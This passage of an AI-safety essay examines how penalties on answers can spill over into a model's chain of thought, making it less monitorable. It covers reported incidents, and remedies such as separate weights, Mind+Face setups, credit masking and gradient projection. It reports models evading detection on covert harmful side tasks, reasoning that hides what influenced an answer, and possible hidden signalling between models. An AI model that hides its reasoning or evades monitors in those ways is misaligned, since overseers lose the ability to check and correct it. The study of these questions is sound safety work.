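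A result from SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which a model must secretly carry out a second, harmful task, could fit that suspicion. Mythos Preview succeeded without detection in about 3.8 percent of attempts with long reasoning, compared with about 0 percent for earlier models. But Mythos Preview is also much more capable than those models, which could explain the difference, and Anthropic has not reported repeating the training without the error.

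Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes this as at least the second independent incident at Anthropic. An earlier error exposed less than 0.01 percent of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. The paper praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, but OpenAI later discovered a case of its own.

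### Why the accidents don't bound spillover

Indirect pressure could still be harmful even though direct grading did no visible harm. Rewards on answers apply throughout training, whereas direct grading applied to only 1.5 or 8 percent of it, so indirect pressure could add up to more even if it is weaker per episode. The repeated training of GPT-5.4 Instant doesn't rule this out, because both versions presumably had the same rewards on their answers. Any spillover from those rewards would be the same in both and wouldn't show up in the comparison.

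Checks for exposure also miss spillover. Redwood Research suggests replacing the reasoning in a random sample of trajectories, leaving everything else fixed, and checking whether the reward changes. This is a good way to catch a grader that reads the reasoning, but with spillover the reward would stay the same because it never depended on the reasoning.

Both reviews suggest that spillover may matter more than the accidents. In the review of Anthropic's incidents, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Claude models put significantly less of their reasoning into words than OpenAI's models do. He attributes this largely to training that in effect optimizes the reasoning. He thinks this happens mainly because Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between its reasoning and its output, and sometimes reasons in the output.

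Anthropic describes a similar mechanism in Mythos Preview, which occasionally writes text that resembles its reasoning in messages to the user, where training does score it. Anthropic says this scoring could make the reasoning itself more user-friendly and less likely to reveal secrets. The overlap $h \cdot g_o$ should be large in this case. Neither Greenblatt nor Anthropic reports measuring the effect.

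Both companies also train new models on transcripts from older ones, which can also make reasoning less revealing. Anthropic says this practice goes back to models that had some incentive to minimize harmful content in their reasoning. A new model could therefore inherit the effects of direct or indirect pressure on older models' reasoning, even if its own graders had no access to any reasoning.

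### A decline with several possible causes

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a substantial fall in monitorability. On Guan and colleagues' evaluations, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning gives a monitor less information than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most reasoning lengths. The 2025 finding that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability is therefore no longer a reliable guide to newer models.

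Most of the gap arises because Astra reasons more briefly and more often leaves its reasoning empty or nearly empty. When both models reason at similar, longer lengths, the gap largely closes on three evaluations but remains on two others. One of those two adds a patient's own diagnosis to a medical case. The patient's opinion shifts Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning looks like an independent argument.

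Astra's final answers in that evaluation acknowledge the patient's opinion more often than Sol's do, even though its reasoning does so less often. The simplest kind of parametric spillover would make reasoning and answers both more open or both less open. The opposite differences seen here would fit the toy model in which a shared weight moves a remark between the reasoning and the answer, but they could equally result from unrelated changes between the two models.

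Astra is also much better at following instructions about its own reasoning, such as a ban on certain words. It complied in 60.9 percent of chains of thought that were 750 to 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 percent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. This ability improved during reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had not seen in previous models.

OpenAI is still investigating why. It is fairly confident that graders put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning, so indirect pressure remains a possible cause. But Astra can also do much more without writing any reasoning, which gives it more freedom over what it does write, and OpenAI found that this ability rose together with control over the reasoning.

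At the same time, OpenAI also changed its pre-training data and its grading during reinforcement learning to improve the model's behaviour. Fortune (2026) also reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which run the same layers repeatedly and so allow more serial computation before each token. OpenAI is quite confident that architectural changes don't explain the increase in control, but that statement doesn't cover the shorter reasoning, which accounts for most of the fall in monitorability.

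To isolate spillover, a developer would need to repeat part of such a run without a particular output penalty, then compare how often the reasoning in each run mentions what the penalty targets. The developer should compare these rates both overall and among chains of thought of similar length, since a penalty might act partly by shortening the reasoning. This would be expensive for a large model, but OpenAI has already repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant to study a much smaller source of pressure.

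## Separate parameters for reasoning and answers

Parametric spillover depends on weights used to generate both the reasoning and the answer, so an obvious remedy is to use separate weights for the answer. The separate part can be as small as a last layer or as large as a second model. In every case, a program switches weights when it detects the tag that closes the reasoning.

### A separate output layer

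The smallest change is to give answers their own head, a second copy of the matrix that turns feature vectors into next-token scores. Penalizing "detector" in answers would then not change the matrix that scores "detector" in the reasoning. This removes the effect that Tomek Korbak suspected in the experiments with penalized words.

The trunk, which is everything below the head, is still shared. It computes the feature vectors for both texts, and the answer's gradient passes through the new head into it. In the toy model with three weights, $a$ and $b$ already act like separate heads and $s$ like the trunk, yet about two thirds of the spillover comes through the parametric route. The networks in the multi-task studies also had separate heads, and a badly chosen partner task still made them less accurate.

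A separate head should therefore help most when the penalty targets a particular word. It should help much less when the penalty targets a topic, such as admitting to having read a checking program. To avoid a topic however it is worded, the model has to change what its feature vectors represent, and those changes happen in the trunk.

In a comment on the research note by Marks and colleagues, Korbak suggested using two separate vocabularies, so that "detector" would be one token in the reasoning and a different token in the answer. This has the same effect as a separate head. It also gives each word two input embeddings, which would indicate to the trunk whether a token belongs to the reasoning or the answer, and that might reduce the overlap inside the trunk too. But a developer would probably create the second vocabulary by copying the first, so the two would start out identical and would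 have to diverge during training.

### An adapter that switches on for the answer

A LoRA adapter, which adds a trainable matrix $\Delta$ to a frozen weight matrix $W$, is normally active on every token, including those in the reasoning. *Activated LoRA* (Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version that switches on partway through the text.

The switch acts on the attention layers, through which each token draws on earlier ones. A layer computes a key, a value and a query for every token. It compares the current token's query with the earlier keys to decide how much of each earlier value to use. If $x_t$ is the layer's input at token $t$ and the adapter switches on at token $t_0$, the key is

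$$k_t = \begin{cases} x_t W_K & \text{if } t < t_0,\\ x_t (W_K + \Delta_K) & \text{if } t \ge t_0.\end{cases}$$

Queries and values work the same way. Greenewald and colleagues proved that all the model's internal states before $t_0$ are identical to the base model's. If $t_0$ is the first token after the reasoning, the adapter can't affect the reasoning, whatever it has learned.

They wanted this property for speed. A serving system caches the keys and values of earlier tokens, and an adapter that leaves them unchanged can use the base model's cache instead of recomputing it. *Glance* (2026), which describes a language model that ranks search results, confirms that a small model's cached states were bit-for-bit identical to the base model's when the adapter stayed off until the ranking step. Ranking quality was about the same as with an adapter that was always on (0.740 against 0.744 on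 one benchmark, and 0.351 for both on another). The always-on adapter also changed the wording of the reply to one of two chat prompts, although it was trained only for ranking. Two prompts are a very small sample, but a switched adapter rules out this kind of side effect.

Changing adapters during generation is also practical. *MixReasoning* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) trained an adapter to make reasoning concise and varied its strength within a single response. The program turned the adapter off when the model's next-token predictions became uncertain over a window of 16 tokens, and on again when confidence recovered. On AIME problems, Qwen3-8B switched 66 times. The average response fell from 11,975 tokens to 8,873, and accuracy rose slightly, from 64.7 percent to 67.3. A model that can switch this often should be able to switch once, at the end of the reasoning. But this adapter is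 used to generate parts of the reasoning, so the results don't show whether separation protects the reasoning.

Switched adapters can be somewhat less capable than ordinary ones. Greenewald and colleagues found that switched adapters sometimes need a higher rank, meaning more trainable weights. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) mentions slightly worse performance on complex tasks, such as those with outputs of several tokens, and answers to users are often hundreds of tokens long. Switched adapters are probably less capable because they have to use the keys and values that the base model stored for earlier tokens, whereas an ordinary adapter can alter those keys and values to store information that the output will need.

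With a frozen base model, a penalty on the answer can't change the reasoning by either route, but a correctness reward also can't improve it. A developer could train the reasoning first, freeze it, and then train only the answer's adapter with the penalty. This would work for a final stage that polishes answers, but not for a run that trains correctness and wording together.

### The leak through attention

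Suppose that the reasoning has its own trainable weights $\theta_c$, the answer has $\theta_o$, and the two have no weights in common. A penalty on the answer can still change $\theta_c$, because the answer's gradient flows back through attention into the processing of the reasoning, just as it does in a single model. For a fixed text, that gradient is

$$\nabla_{\theta_c} \log p(o \mid c,q) = \sum_{t<t_0} \left[\left(\frac{\partial k_t}{\partial \theta_c}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial \log p(o \mid c,q)}{\partial k_t} + \left(\frac{\partial v_t}{\partial \theta_c}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial \log p(o \mid c,q)}{\partial v_t}\right],$$

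where $k_t$ and $v_t$ stand for the keys and values at token $t$ in all layers. Each term measures how the stored states affect the answer and how $\theta_c$ affects those states. The penalty can therefore adjust $\theta_c$ so that the answer picks up less about, say, a checking program. Because part of $g_o$ lies in $\theta_c$, $h \cdot g_o$ need not be zero, and the wording of the reasoning can change too.

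A stop-gradient on the cached keys and values blocks this path by treating them as constants in the answer's gradient. *FineART* (2026), a paper on two-armed robots, points out that this changes which weights receive a gradient without changing what the model computes. The answer tokens can still attend to everything in the cache. In an ordinary model with one set of weights, a stop-gradient wouldn't be enough, because the gradient from the answer's own tokens would still update the shared weights directly.

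Robotics offers the best evidence that such leaks can matter. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg et al., 2025) studied robots controlled by a pretrained vision-language model and a smaller "action expert" with its own weights. The two parts interact only through attention. When the expert's gradients flowed into the larger model, the robots often became worse at following instructions. For example, one robot was told to put a spoon in a bin but picked up a piece of trash instead.

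Driess and colleagues added a stop-gradient and trained the larger model to predict the actions directly as tokens. On a task of putting items in a drawer, this system followed instructions better than an otherwise identical one without the stop-gradient. On a table-clearing task, the version without it also did well when trained for a single type of robot. Training on general image and text data also preserved instruction-following, even without the stop-gradient.

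The harm probably came largely from the action expert's random starting weights, which produce disruptive gradients early in training. An answer-writer that starts as a copy of a trained language model wouldn't have this problem. So the robotics results show that gradients leaking through attention can damage another part of a model, but not how large the leak would be under an output penalty.

Driess and colleagues also found that freezing the larger model entirely didn't work, with performance as low as 0 percent. They think cutting the gradient makes sense only if the larger model has its own training signal for the task. Providing that signal increased their training computation by about 20 percent. In reinforcement learning, the correctness reward already gives the reasoning such a signal.

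Cutting the gradient may still reduce performance somewhat. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, trained models in which the loss on each token couldn't send gradients to any earlier position. For a model the size of the smallest GPT-2, this raised the prediction loss from 3.28 to 3.40. A model that couldn't read earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. So earlier positions compute most of what later tokens need even if training never rewards them for it. But the gap between restricted and ordinary models grew with model size, up to the largest model tested, which had 2.8 billion weights. On an artificial task that required preparing information in advance, the restricted models did little or no better than always answering zero.

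The cut between reasoning and answer would be much narrower than this, since reasoning tokens could still send gradients to one another. It might even help monitoring. Wu and colleagues found signs that models doing multiplication learn to prepare results at filler tokens, whose text contains no information about the calculation. With the gradient cut, an answer's reward could no longer train the reasoning weights to prepare results in internal states without showing them in the text, and could improve the reasoning only by changing which text the model writes.

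### An experiment with two adapters

An experiment from November 2026 superficially resembles a test of separate weights. In *Reasoning Supervision and Capability Retention in LoRA Domain Adaptation*, Ashkboos, Desai and Ghita (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to sort financial headlines into 35 kinds of event, using labels and written reasoning that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, generated for 200,000 headlines. In one design, a single adapter of rank 32 learned both the labels and the reasoning. In another, they divided the same total rank between a trace adapter, for the reasoning, and a label adapter, trying splits of 16 and 16, 24 and 8, and 8 and 24.

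The two adapters did no better than one. Both designs also did worse than training on labels alone by most measures of classification.

This result says little about spillover, because the adapters were never isolated from each other. Both were active on every token, so the label adapter also helped write the reasoning. The trace adapter learned from the label loss as well as the reasoning loss. After training, the researchers merged the two into a single update,

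$$\Delta W = A_{\text{trace}} B_{\text{trace}} + A_{\text{label}} B_{\text{label}},$$

which has a rank of at most 32. One adapter of rank 32 can represent exactly the same updates, so the designs differ only in how training arrives at the final weights. The evaluations also ran with the model's thinking mode disabled, so they couldn't show whether its reasoning had changed.

Another comparison in the paper is more relevant to shared weights. In some single-adapter runs, the loss covered only the label, but the input still included the reasoning. When the researchers tested these models without reasoning, they ranked the correct label first for about 57 percent of headlines, compared with 53 percent before training and 80 to 84 percent after training on labels without reasoning. So what a model learns about writing an answer in one context may transfer poorly to another, even when every weight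 is shared. But the reasoning usually leads to the label, so the model may simply have learned to copy the label from the reasoning, which would not help when the reasoning is missing.

To test isolation, an experimenter would activate the trace adapter only on reasoning tokens and the label adapter only on answer tokens, apply a stop-gradient to the cached states, and examine the reasoning the model writes afterwards.

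### Two whole models

The most complete separation uses two models. The Mind writes the reasoning, and the Face reads the question and the reasoning and writes the answer. Marks and colleagues call this Mind+Face. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, proposed it as Shoggoth+Face, after the monster some people use to symbolize the strange workings of a language model behind a friendly mask.

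The Face computes its own keys and values for everything it reads, so it depends on the Mind only through the text. Gradients can't pass through the discrete choices made in sampling that text, so this separation removes parametric spillover without a stop-gradient.

Marks and colleagues tested a simple version on the tasks described earlier, using two copies of Qwen3-4B trained side by side. On the puzzles, "detector" sometimes remained in the Mind's reasoning, but results varied widely between runs. In five of ten runs on the terminal task, "ground truth" was more common in the Mind's reasoning than in a single penalized model's.

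The researchers consider this some evidence for the method. The other five runs are just as informative, because the phrase stayed rare even though no weights were shared. One of the researchers took the incomplete protection as evidence of conditional spillover. The note doesn't report how Mind+Face affected the reasoning when a second language model judged the answers. That result would be more useful, because a separate output layer might be enough to handle a penalty on one phrase.

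Conditional spillover remains because both models receive the same reward. The penalty therefore still discourages reasoning that leads the Face to use the penalized word. Credit masking could remove this pressure by leaving the penalty out of the Mind's update.

The toy model suggests why the runs might differ so much. The pressure on the Mind lasts only as long as its wording affects whether the Face mentions the word. If the Face quickly learns to leave the word out whatever it reads, the pressure fades and the Mind can keep using the word. The table shows the toy model after ten steps with a learning rate of 1 for the Mind. The word starts in 50 percent of chains of thought and 62 percent of answers.

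| Design | Word in reasoning | Word in answers |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 12% | 5% |
| Mind+Face, same learning rate | 32% | 7% |
| Face learns four times as fast | 42% | 1% |
| Face learns a quarter as fast | 25% | 30% |
| Face is frozen | 26% | 56% |

Small differences in how soon the Face adapts could therefore lead to quite different reasoning. If this happened in the experiments, training the Face faster or starting its training earlier would be an easy improvement.

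Another suggestion in the comments on the note was to train a model to help a weaker one that doesn't itself learn during the task, so that the weaker model could refuse to carry out ideas that exploit the reward. This arrangement is risky with an output penalty, because a frozen Face can't learn to leave out the word, so the only way to raise the reward is to change the reasoning. In the toy model with a frozen Face (the last row), the word's frequency in the reasoning is still falling by almost two percentage points per step at the end, compared with less than one when both models learn at the same rate.

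Even a successful Mind+Face system would have a drawback. One participant in *Why Don't We Just… Shoggoth+Face+Paraphraser?*, an online discussion involving Abram Demski, objected that the reasoning is still trained to support a Face that may be deceptive. If training rewards answers that hide something, it also rewards a Mind that works out how to hide it. Ideally, the Mind does this openly, so that a monitor can compare its reasoning with the answer. But the Mind could keep this skill if developers later discarded the Face and trained the Mind to answer users directly.

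The same discussion raises the possibility that a Mind could influence the Face through patterns in the text that people wouldn't notice. One proposed defence is to have a third model paraphrase the reasoning before the Face reads it. This would work only if the paraphraser changed the wording enough to destroy these patterns and wasn't susceptible to them.

### What a second model costs

A second model of the same size doubles the memory needed for weights, and the Face has to process the whole chain of thought before it can begin its output. One of the researchers behind the note explained that the total computation is at most twice that of a single model, because the system could run both models on every token and use the output of whichever one's turn it is. The researchers' unoptimized Mind+Face runs on the terminal task took 30 percent longer than single-model runs with the same number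 of episodes.

The extra compute depends heavily on the size of the Face. For a response with 3,000 tokens of reasoning and 200 of answer, a single model processes 3,200 tokens, not counting the question. With a Face of equal size, the two models process 6,200 tokens, which takes 94 percent more compute. A Face a tenth of the size adds only about 4 percent.

The added delay for the user can be much smaller than the added computation. A model can process existing text in parallel but has to generate new text one token at a time. According to Lu and colleagues, processing even a long passage often takes about as long as generating one or two tokens.

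A switched adapter uses even fewer resources, since it needs little extra memory and can use the existing cache. Li, Greenewald and colleagues measured up to 58 times lower latency than with ordinary adapters, but for outputs of only 16 tokens. The advantage would be smaller for long answers, where generation takes most of the time. *LiveLoRA* (2026) lists other systems that share cached states between adapters or transfer them between models. Sharing a cache while serving users can't cause spillover, because no training takes place. But if the answer-writer uses the reasoning model's cache during training, gradients from the answer flow back through attention into the reasoning model unless a stop-gradient blocks them.

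Kokotajlo used to think that companies would reject the design as too expensive, even if it worked. In the comments on the note, he became more optimistic because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic show users a summary of the reasoning instead of the original. He argued that if they already pass the full reasoning to a separate summarizer, they might be willing to have a separate model write the answer too. He also suggested keeping the summarizer as a third model, which would describe the reasoning accurately while removing dangerous information.

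A Face's task is harder than a summarizer's, since users depend on the answer itself. One participant in the discussion with Demski expected a fairly weak model, perhaps 2024's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to be enough. A weak Face would also be less able to plan a deception that the reasoning doesn't mention. It could probably turn a clear conclusion into a polite explanation, but it might introduce errors into a long program or proof. The Mind could prevent this by drafting the full program in its reasoning for the Face to copy. The system would then generate the program twice, but a monitor could check the draft.

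## Masking and projecting gradients within one model

A second model or a switched adapter protects the reasoning by giving the answer its own weights. A trainer can instead keep one set of weights and change how the penalty updates them, by not applying it to some tokens, removing part of its gradient, or letting it update only chosen weights.

### Withholding the penalty from reasoning tokens

Credit masking handles the correctness reward and the output penalty separately. For each question, the trainer takes these steps:

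1. Sample a group of responses, and compute both the correctness reward and the penalty for each.
2. Turn them into two separate advantages, $A_{\text{task}}$ and $A_{\text{pen}}$, each measured against its own group average.
3. Apply $A_{\text{task}}$ to every token, but $A_{\text{pen}}$ only to the answer tokens.

One response then contributes

$$A_{\text{task}}\big(\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c \mid q)+\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(o \mid c,q)\big)+A_{\text{pen}}\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(o \mid c,q).$$

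The missing term is $A_{\text{pen}}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c \mid q)$, which produces $g_c$ and therefore conditional spillover. The last term produces $g_o$, so parametric spillover remains.

Suppose all eight responses in a group are correct and four of the answers contain the penalized word. Ordinary GRPO gives an advantage of −1 to every token of those four responses and +1 to every token of the others, so it discourages whatever reasoning came before the word. With credit masking, the reasoning tokens get zero because all eight responses are equally correct, and only the answer tokens get −1 or +1.

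Pavlenko, Golubev and colleagues (2026), in *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards*, used this kind of masking for a different purpose. They trained Qwen2.5 models to solve mathematics problems and then state their confidence in each solution. They applied the correctness reward only to the solution's tokens and a calibration reward only to the tokens stating confidence. They compared this with an existing method that adds the two rewards and applies the total to every token.

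Masking had little effect on accuracy. On the MATH500 benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 75.1 percent of problems with masking and 75.0 percent with the combined reward. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3.2 percentage points with masking and 4.3 without it. On harder competition problems, accuracy was again about equal, but the gap was larger with masking (12.6 points, compared with 9.2 without it).

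The combined reward failed when Pavlenko and colleagues measured calibration with a logarithmic score instead of squared error. The model often learned to refuse to answer and report almost no confidence. The arithmetic suggests why. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ and honestly reports $p$, its average combined reward is

$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below about 0.65. Refusing with zero confidence earns about zero, so it pays better than attempting a hard problem. With squared error, the average is $p^2$, which is never negative. This is an extreme case of the conditional route. With masking, the logarithmic score worked well, and accuracy reached 76.7 percent after a longer run.

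Pavlenko and colleagues also found that the choice of baseline matters. Their best version compared each self-assessment only with others in the group whose solutions were also correct, or also incorrect. For an output penalty, the equivalent would be to compare answers whose reasoning also mentions the word. A program would then have to read the reasoning, but on average this wouldn't put pressure on the reasoning, because the advantage applies only to answer tokens.

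Credit masking doesn't protect reasoning that a model writes inside its answer. Another difficulty is that agents alternate between reasoning and messages, so if a penalty on a late message also updates earlier messages, it can change text that later reasoning draws on.

In the toy model with three weights, masking leaves about two thirds of the first step's spillover, and all of the remaining spillover is parametric. Pavlenko and colleagues measured accuracy and calibration, which can't show whether the calibration reward changed the wording of solutions through the shared weights.

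### Projecting one gradient away from another

To reduce parametric spillover without separating the weights, the trainer has to change $g_o$ itself. PCGrad, the 2020 method by Yu and colleagues, does this for objectives whose gradients conflict. The trainer computes a gradient $g_i$ for each objective and compares it with the others in random order. Whenever $g_i \cdot g_j$ is negative, the trainer replaces $g_i$ with

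$$g_i - \frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\lVert g_j \rVert^2}\, g_j.$$

The new vector is perpendicular to $g_j$, so a small step along it no longer harms objective $j$. If the inner product is zero or positive, $g_i$ is unchanged. The trainer then adds up the resulting gradients and passes the sum to the optimizer.

Yu and colleagues tested PCGrad on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. A single network trained with PCGrad learned all ten tasks in the smaller collection and about 70 percent of the fifty in the larger one, while ordinary joint training learned less than half of either. Separate networks did as well as PCGrad but needed about 2 million more samples for the ten tasks and 15 million more for the fifty. On a collection of 20 image-classification tasks, PCGrad reached 71 percent accuracy, compared with 67.7 percent for separate networks.

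PCGrad's theoretical guarantee is weaker. Yu and colleagues proved that, for two convex losses, PCGrad reaches either the minimum of the summed loss or a point where the two gradients are exactly opposite. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning*, object that the second outcome could be any Pareto point, where one objective can't improve without harming the other. The endpoint may then depend on where training started. Yu and colleagues expected training to rarely stop at such a point, because noisy gradients are unlikely to be exactly opposite.

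Liu and colleagues' alternative, CAGrad, stays close to the average gradient $g_0$. It chooses the update $d$ that gives the worst-off objective the most improvement:

$$\max_d \min_i\; g_i \cdot d \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert d - g_0 \rVert \le c\,\lVert g_0 \rVert.$$

CAGrad converges to a point where the gradient of the average loss is zero when $c$ is below 1, and it is ordinary gradient descent when $c=0$. Neither method protects the reasoning unless the trainer makes protecting it one of the objectives.

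Suppose a trainer applies PCGrad to the correctness reward and the output penalty. If mentioning the word in the toy model's reasoning doesn't affect correctness, the correctness gradient is zero and can't conflict with the penalty's gradient, so PCGrad leaves all of the spillover. If the word makes a correct answer more likely, the correctness gradient points along $h$, and PCGrad removes the part of the penalty's gradient that makes the word rarer in the reasoning. PCGrad therefore protects text that the task requires, which the correctness reward already supports, but not habitual remarks.

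Conflicts may also be too rare for PCGrad to have much effect. *PiKE* (2025), which proposes a method for choosing training data, reports that the gradients of different tasks seldom conflict in large-scale language-model training and are mostly aligned or close to perpendicular. Those gradients come from predicting different kinds of text, so the gradients from different rewards on the same response may not follow this pattern.

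### Making the reasoning an objective

Projection can work if preserving the reasoning is an objective of its own. In the toy model, write the weights in the order $(a, s, b)$. After credit masking, the penalty's update is $g_o = (0, -0.223, -0.223)$. The direction that raises the reasoning's mention rate is $h = (0.25, 0.25, 0)$. Their inner product is −0.056, so they conflict, and projection gives

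$$g_o + \frac{0.056}{0.125}\,h \approx g_o + 0.447\,h \approx (0.112,\, -0.112,\, -0.223).$$

This update still lowers the shared weight $s$, but by half as much, and raises $a$ to compensate. To first order, the reasoning's mention rate doesn't change. The answer's mention rate falls by 0.075 per unit of learning rate instead of 0.113, so the update keeps about 66 percent of the penalty's effect on the answer.

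The next table shows the toy model after ten steps with a learning rate of 1. Before these steps, the word appears in 50 percent of chains of thought and 62 percent of answers.

| Design | Word in reasoning | Word in answers |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 12% | 5% |
| Credit masking | 19% | 6% |
| Credit masking and separate weights | 50% | 7% |
| Credit masking and projection | 50% | 11% |

Projection keeps the mention rate in the reasoning at exactly 50 percent because the rate depends only on $a+s$, which the projected steps never change. In a real network, the direction of the rate's gradient would change as the weights move, so small errors would accumulate over many steps.

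Projection could slow the penalty's progress much less in a real network than in the toy model. It keeps a share $1-\cos^2$ of the update's direct effect on the answer, where $\cos$ is the cosine between $g_o$ and $h$. In the toy model the cosine is −0.5, so projection keeps 75 percent. (The overall figure is 66 percent because the answer also loses the benefit of reasoning that mentions the word less.) With 99 answer-only weights instead of one, the cosine is −0.07, and projection keeps about 99 percent of the penalty's progress while preventing just as much spillover.

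However, projection in effect rewards the reasoning. Since $h$ is the gradient of the reasoning's mention rate, adding $0.447\,h$ has the same effect as rewarding the model directly, by 0.447, for each chain of thought that mentions the word. The weight of this reward is reset at every step to cancel the spillover. Projection also needs a program that recognizes the property in the reasoning. If the program only looks for a word, training will preserve the word even if the reasoning around it becomes less informative.

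### Finding the directions to protect

A developer who doesn't know in advance which remarks will matter may want to protect the reasoning as a whole. The KL divergence between the current model's reasoning and a reference model's measures overall change, but it is at its minimum when the two models are identical. Its gradient is therefore zero at that point, which leaves no direction to project out.

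Once the model has moved, the KL gradient opposes that movement. In the toy model, the first step would lower the reasoning's mention rate from 50 to 44 percent, and projection would then hold it there. A real network can change in many directions, so each step could cause some new drift before the gradient reflected it.

*Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019) avoids this problem by using the gradients of a network's outputs instead of the gradient of a loss. Moving perpendicular to the gradient of an output leaves that output unchanged to first order. The method was meant to let a network learn a new task without forgetting an old one, and it has one direction for every combination of example and class. *Debugging using Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (2022) stores only the gradient for each example's correct class, then converts the stored gradients into perpendicular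 directions. If $u_1,\dots,u_N$ are those directions, scaled to length 1, the projected update is

$$g^{\perp} = g - \sum_{i=1}^{N} (g \cdot u_i)\,u_i.$$

For a chain of thought, the outputs to protect would be the log-probabilities of its tokens. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) points out that memory grows with the number of stored gradients times the number of weights. A thousand chains of 3,000 tokens have 3 million token gradients. For a model with 4 billion weights, each gradient takes 8 gigabytes at two bytes per entry, so storing them all would take 24 million gigabytes. Storing one gradient per chain would still take 8,000 gigabytes.

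The trainer can't save space by averaging these gradients. The average gradient of $\log p_\theta(c \mid q)$ over chains that the model samples itself is zero, for the same reason that the KL gradient starts at zero. Weighting each chain by whether it has a particular property gives $h$, but the developer has to choose the property.

Some recent methods protect a language model's general abilities more efficiently during safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses a small set of reference gradients, recomputed periodically. To first order, each update therefore avoids harming the chosen abilities, apart from errors due to noise and the delay between refreshes. A trainer could use the same method to protect several properties of the reasoning instead, such as how often it mentions uncertainty or a checking program.

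*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) protects representations instead. A matrix $K$ holds a layer's input vectors from a collection of general text. If a change $\Delta W$ to the layer's weights satisfies $\Delta W K = 0$, the layer's outputs for those inputs stay the same. If this holds in every layer, the whole network computes exactly the same thing on the collected text, however large the weight changes are.

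If $K$ contains inputs from reasoning tokens, this projection could protect the reasoning without a list of properties. But the penalty must still be able to change the answers. Tomihari found average cosines above 0.6 between feature vectors, which suggests that answers and reasoning share many directions. Protecting all of these directions might therefore block much of the penalty, while protecting fewer would again require deciding what matters. Either way, the projection should apply only to the penalty's gradient, since the correctness reward is supposed to change the reasoning.

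### Noisy and partial projection

Even for a known property, the trainer has only a noisy estimate of $h$. If the noise is unrelated to both $h$ and $g_o$, projection removes a share of the spillover equal to the squared cosine between the estimate and the true $h$. With a cosine of 0.5, projection removes only a quarter of the spillover.

In *On the Plasticity and Stability for Post-Training Large Language Models*, Qiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied noisy projection in GRPO. They compared the gradients of the reward and the KL term in an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The two gradients conflicted throughout training in many of the middle and deep MLP layers, which process each token separately. Some conflict is expected, because the KL term pulls the model back from where the reward has moved it.

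Qiang and colleagues argue that PCGrad trusts noisy gradients too much when it removes the entire conflicting component. Their method, Probabilistic Conflict Resolution, removes only a fraction

$$\alpha = \frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{reward}} + \lambda_{\text{KL}}},$$

where each $\lambda$ here is the inverse of a gradient's estimated variance. If the KL gradient is much more precise than the reward gradient, $\alpha$ is close to 1 and the method behaves like PCGrad. Qiang and colleagues apply it only to MLP layers, which gave about the same gain as applying it everywhere and took less time.

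On five mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 67.6 percent, compared with 65.1 percent for GRPO and 66.5 percent for the best rival method. The adaptive fraction also beat fixed fractions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. But the main benchmark comparison doesn't include PCGrad, so it is weak evidence that partial projection is better than full projection. Partial projection also has a drawback for spillover, because with $\alpha = 0.5$ and an exact $h$, half of the parametric spillover would remain.

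Adam can weaken the protection further because it rescales each weight's step, so the step may not be perpendicular to $h$ even when the gradient is. Projecting the final step instead of the gradient would avoid this. Protecting several properties also takes more care. *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) notes that with three or more objectives, a single pass of PCGrad can leave conflicts, because removing one may create another. Repeating the projections fixes this.

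Projection can also require too much memory. *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) describes storing a full gradient for each objective as impractical for large language models, and resolves conflicts in one block of weights at a time. Changes in one block therefore can't compensate for a conflict in another. If each weight in the toy model is its own block, the only conflict is at $s$. Projection cancels the whole update to $s$ and leaves $a$ unchanged, giving $(0, 0, -0.223)$. The reasoning is still safe, but only 44 percent of the penalty's progress remains, compared with 66 percent when the projection covers all the weights together.

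### Projection compared with a weighted sum

Later studies cast doubt on the large gains first reported for PCGrad. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared several specialized optimizers with simply adding up the losses and found that none consistently did better. With standard techniques to stabilize training, including a larger store of past experience and a different way of normalizing rewards, the plain sum matched PCGrad on Meta-World's ten-task benchmark. On the fifty-task benchmark, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant, and its runs took more than a week, compared with about 15 hours for the sum.

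*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar conclusion with models that translate English into two other languages. For English to French and Chinese, every specialized optimizer ended at a trade-off that a fixed weighting of the two losses could also reach. Xin and colleagues also found that results varied six to seven times as much across a coarse search over learning rates as across random seeds, so an under-tuned baseline can easily make a new optimizer look better than it is.

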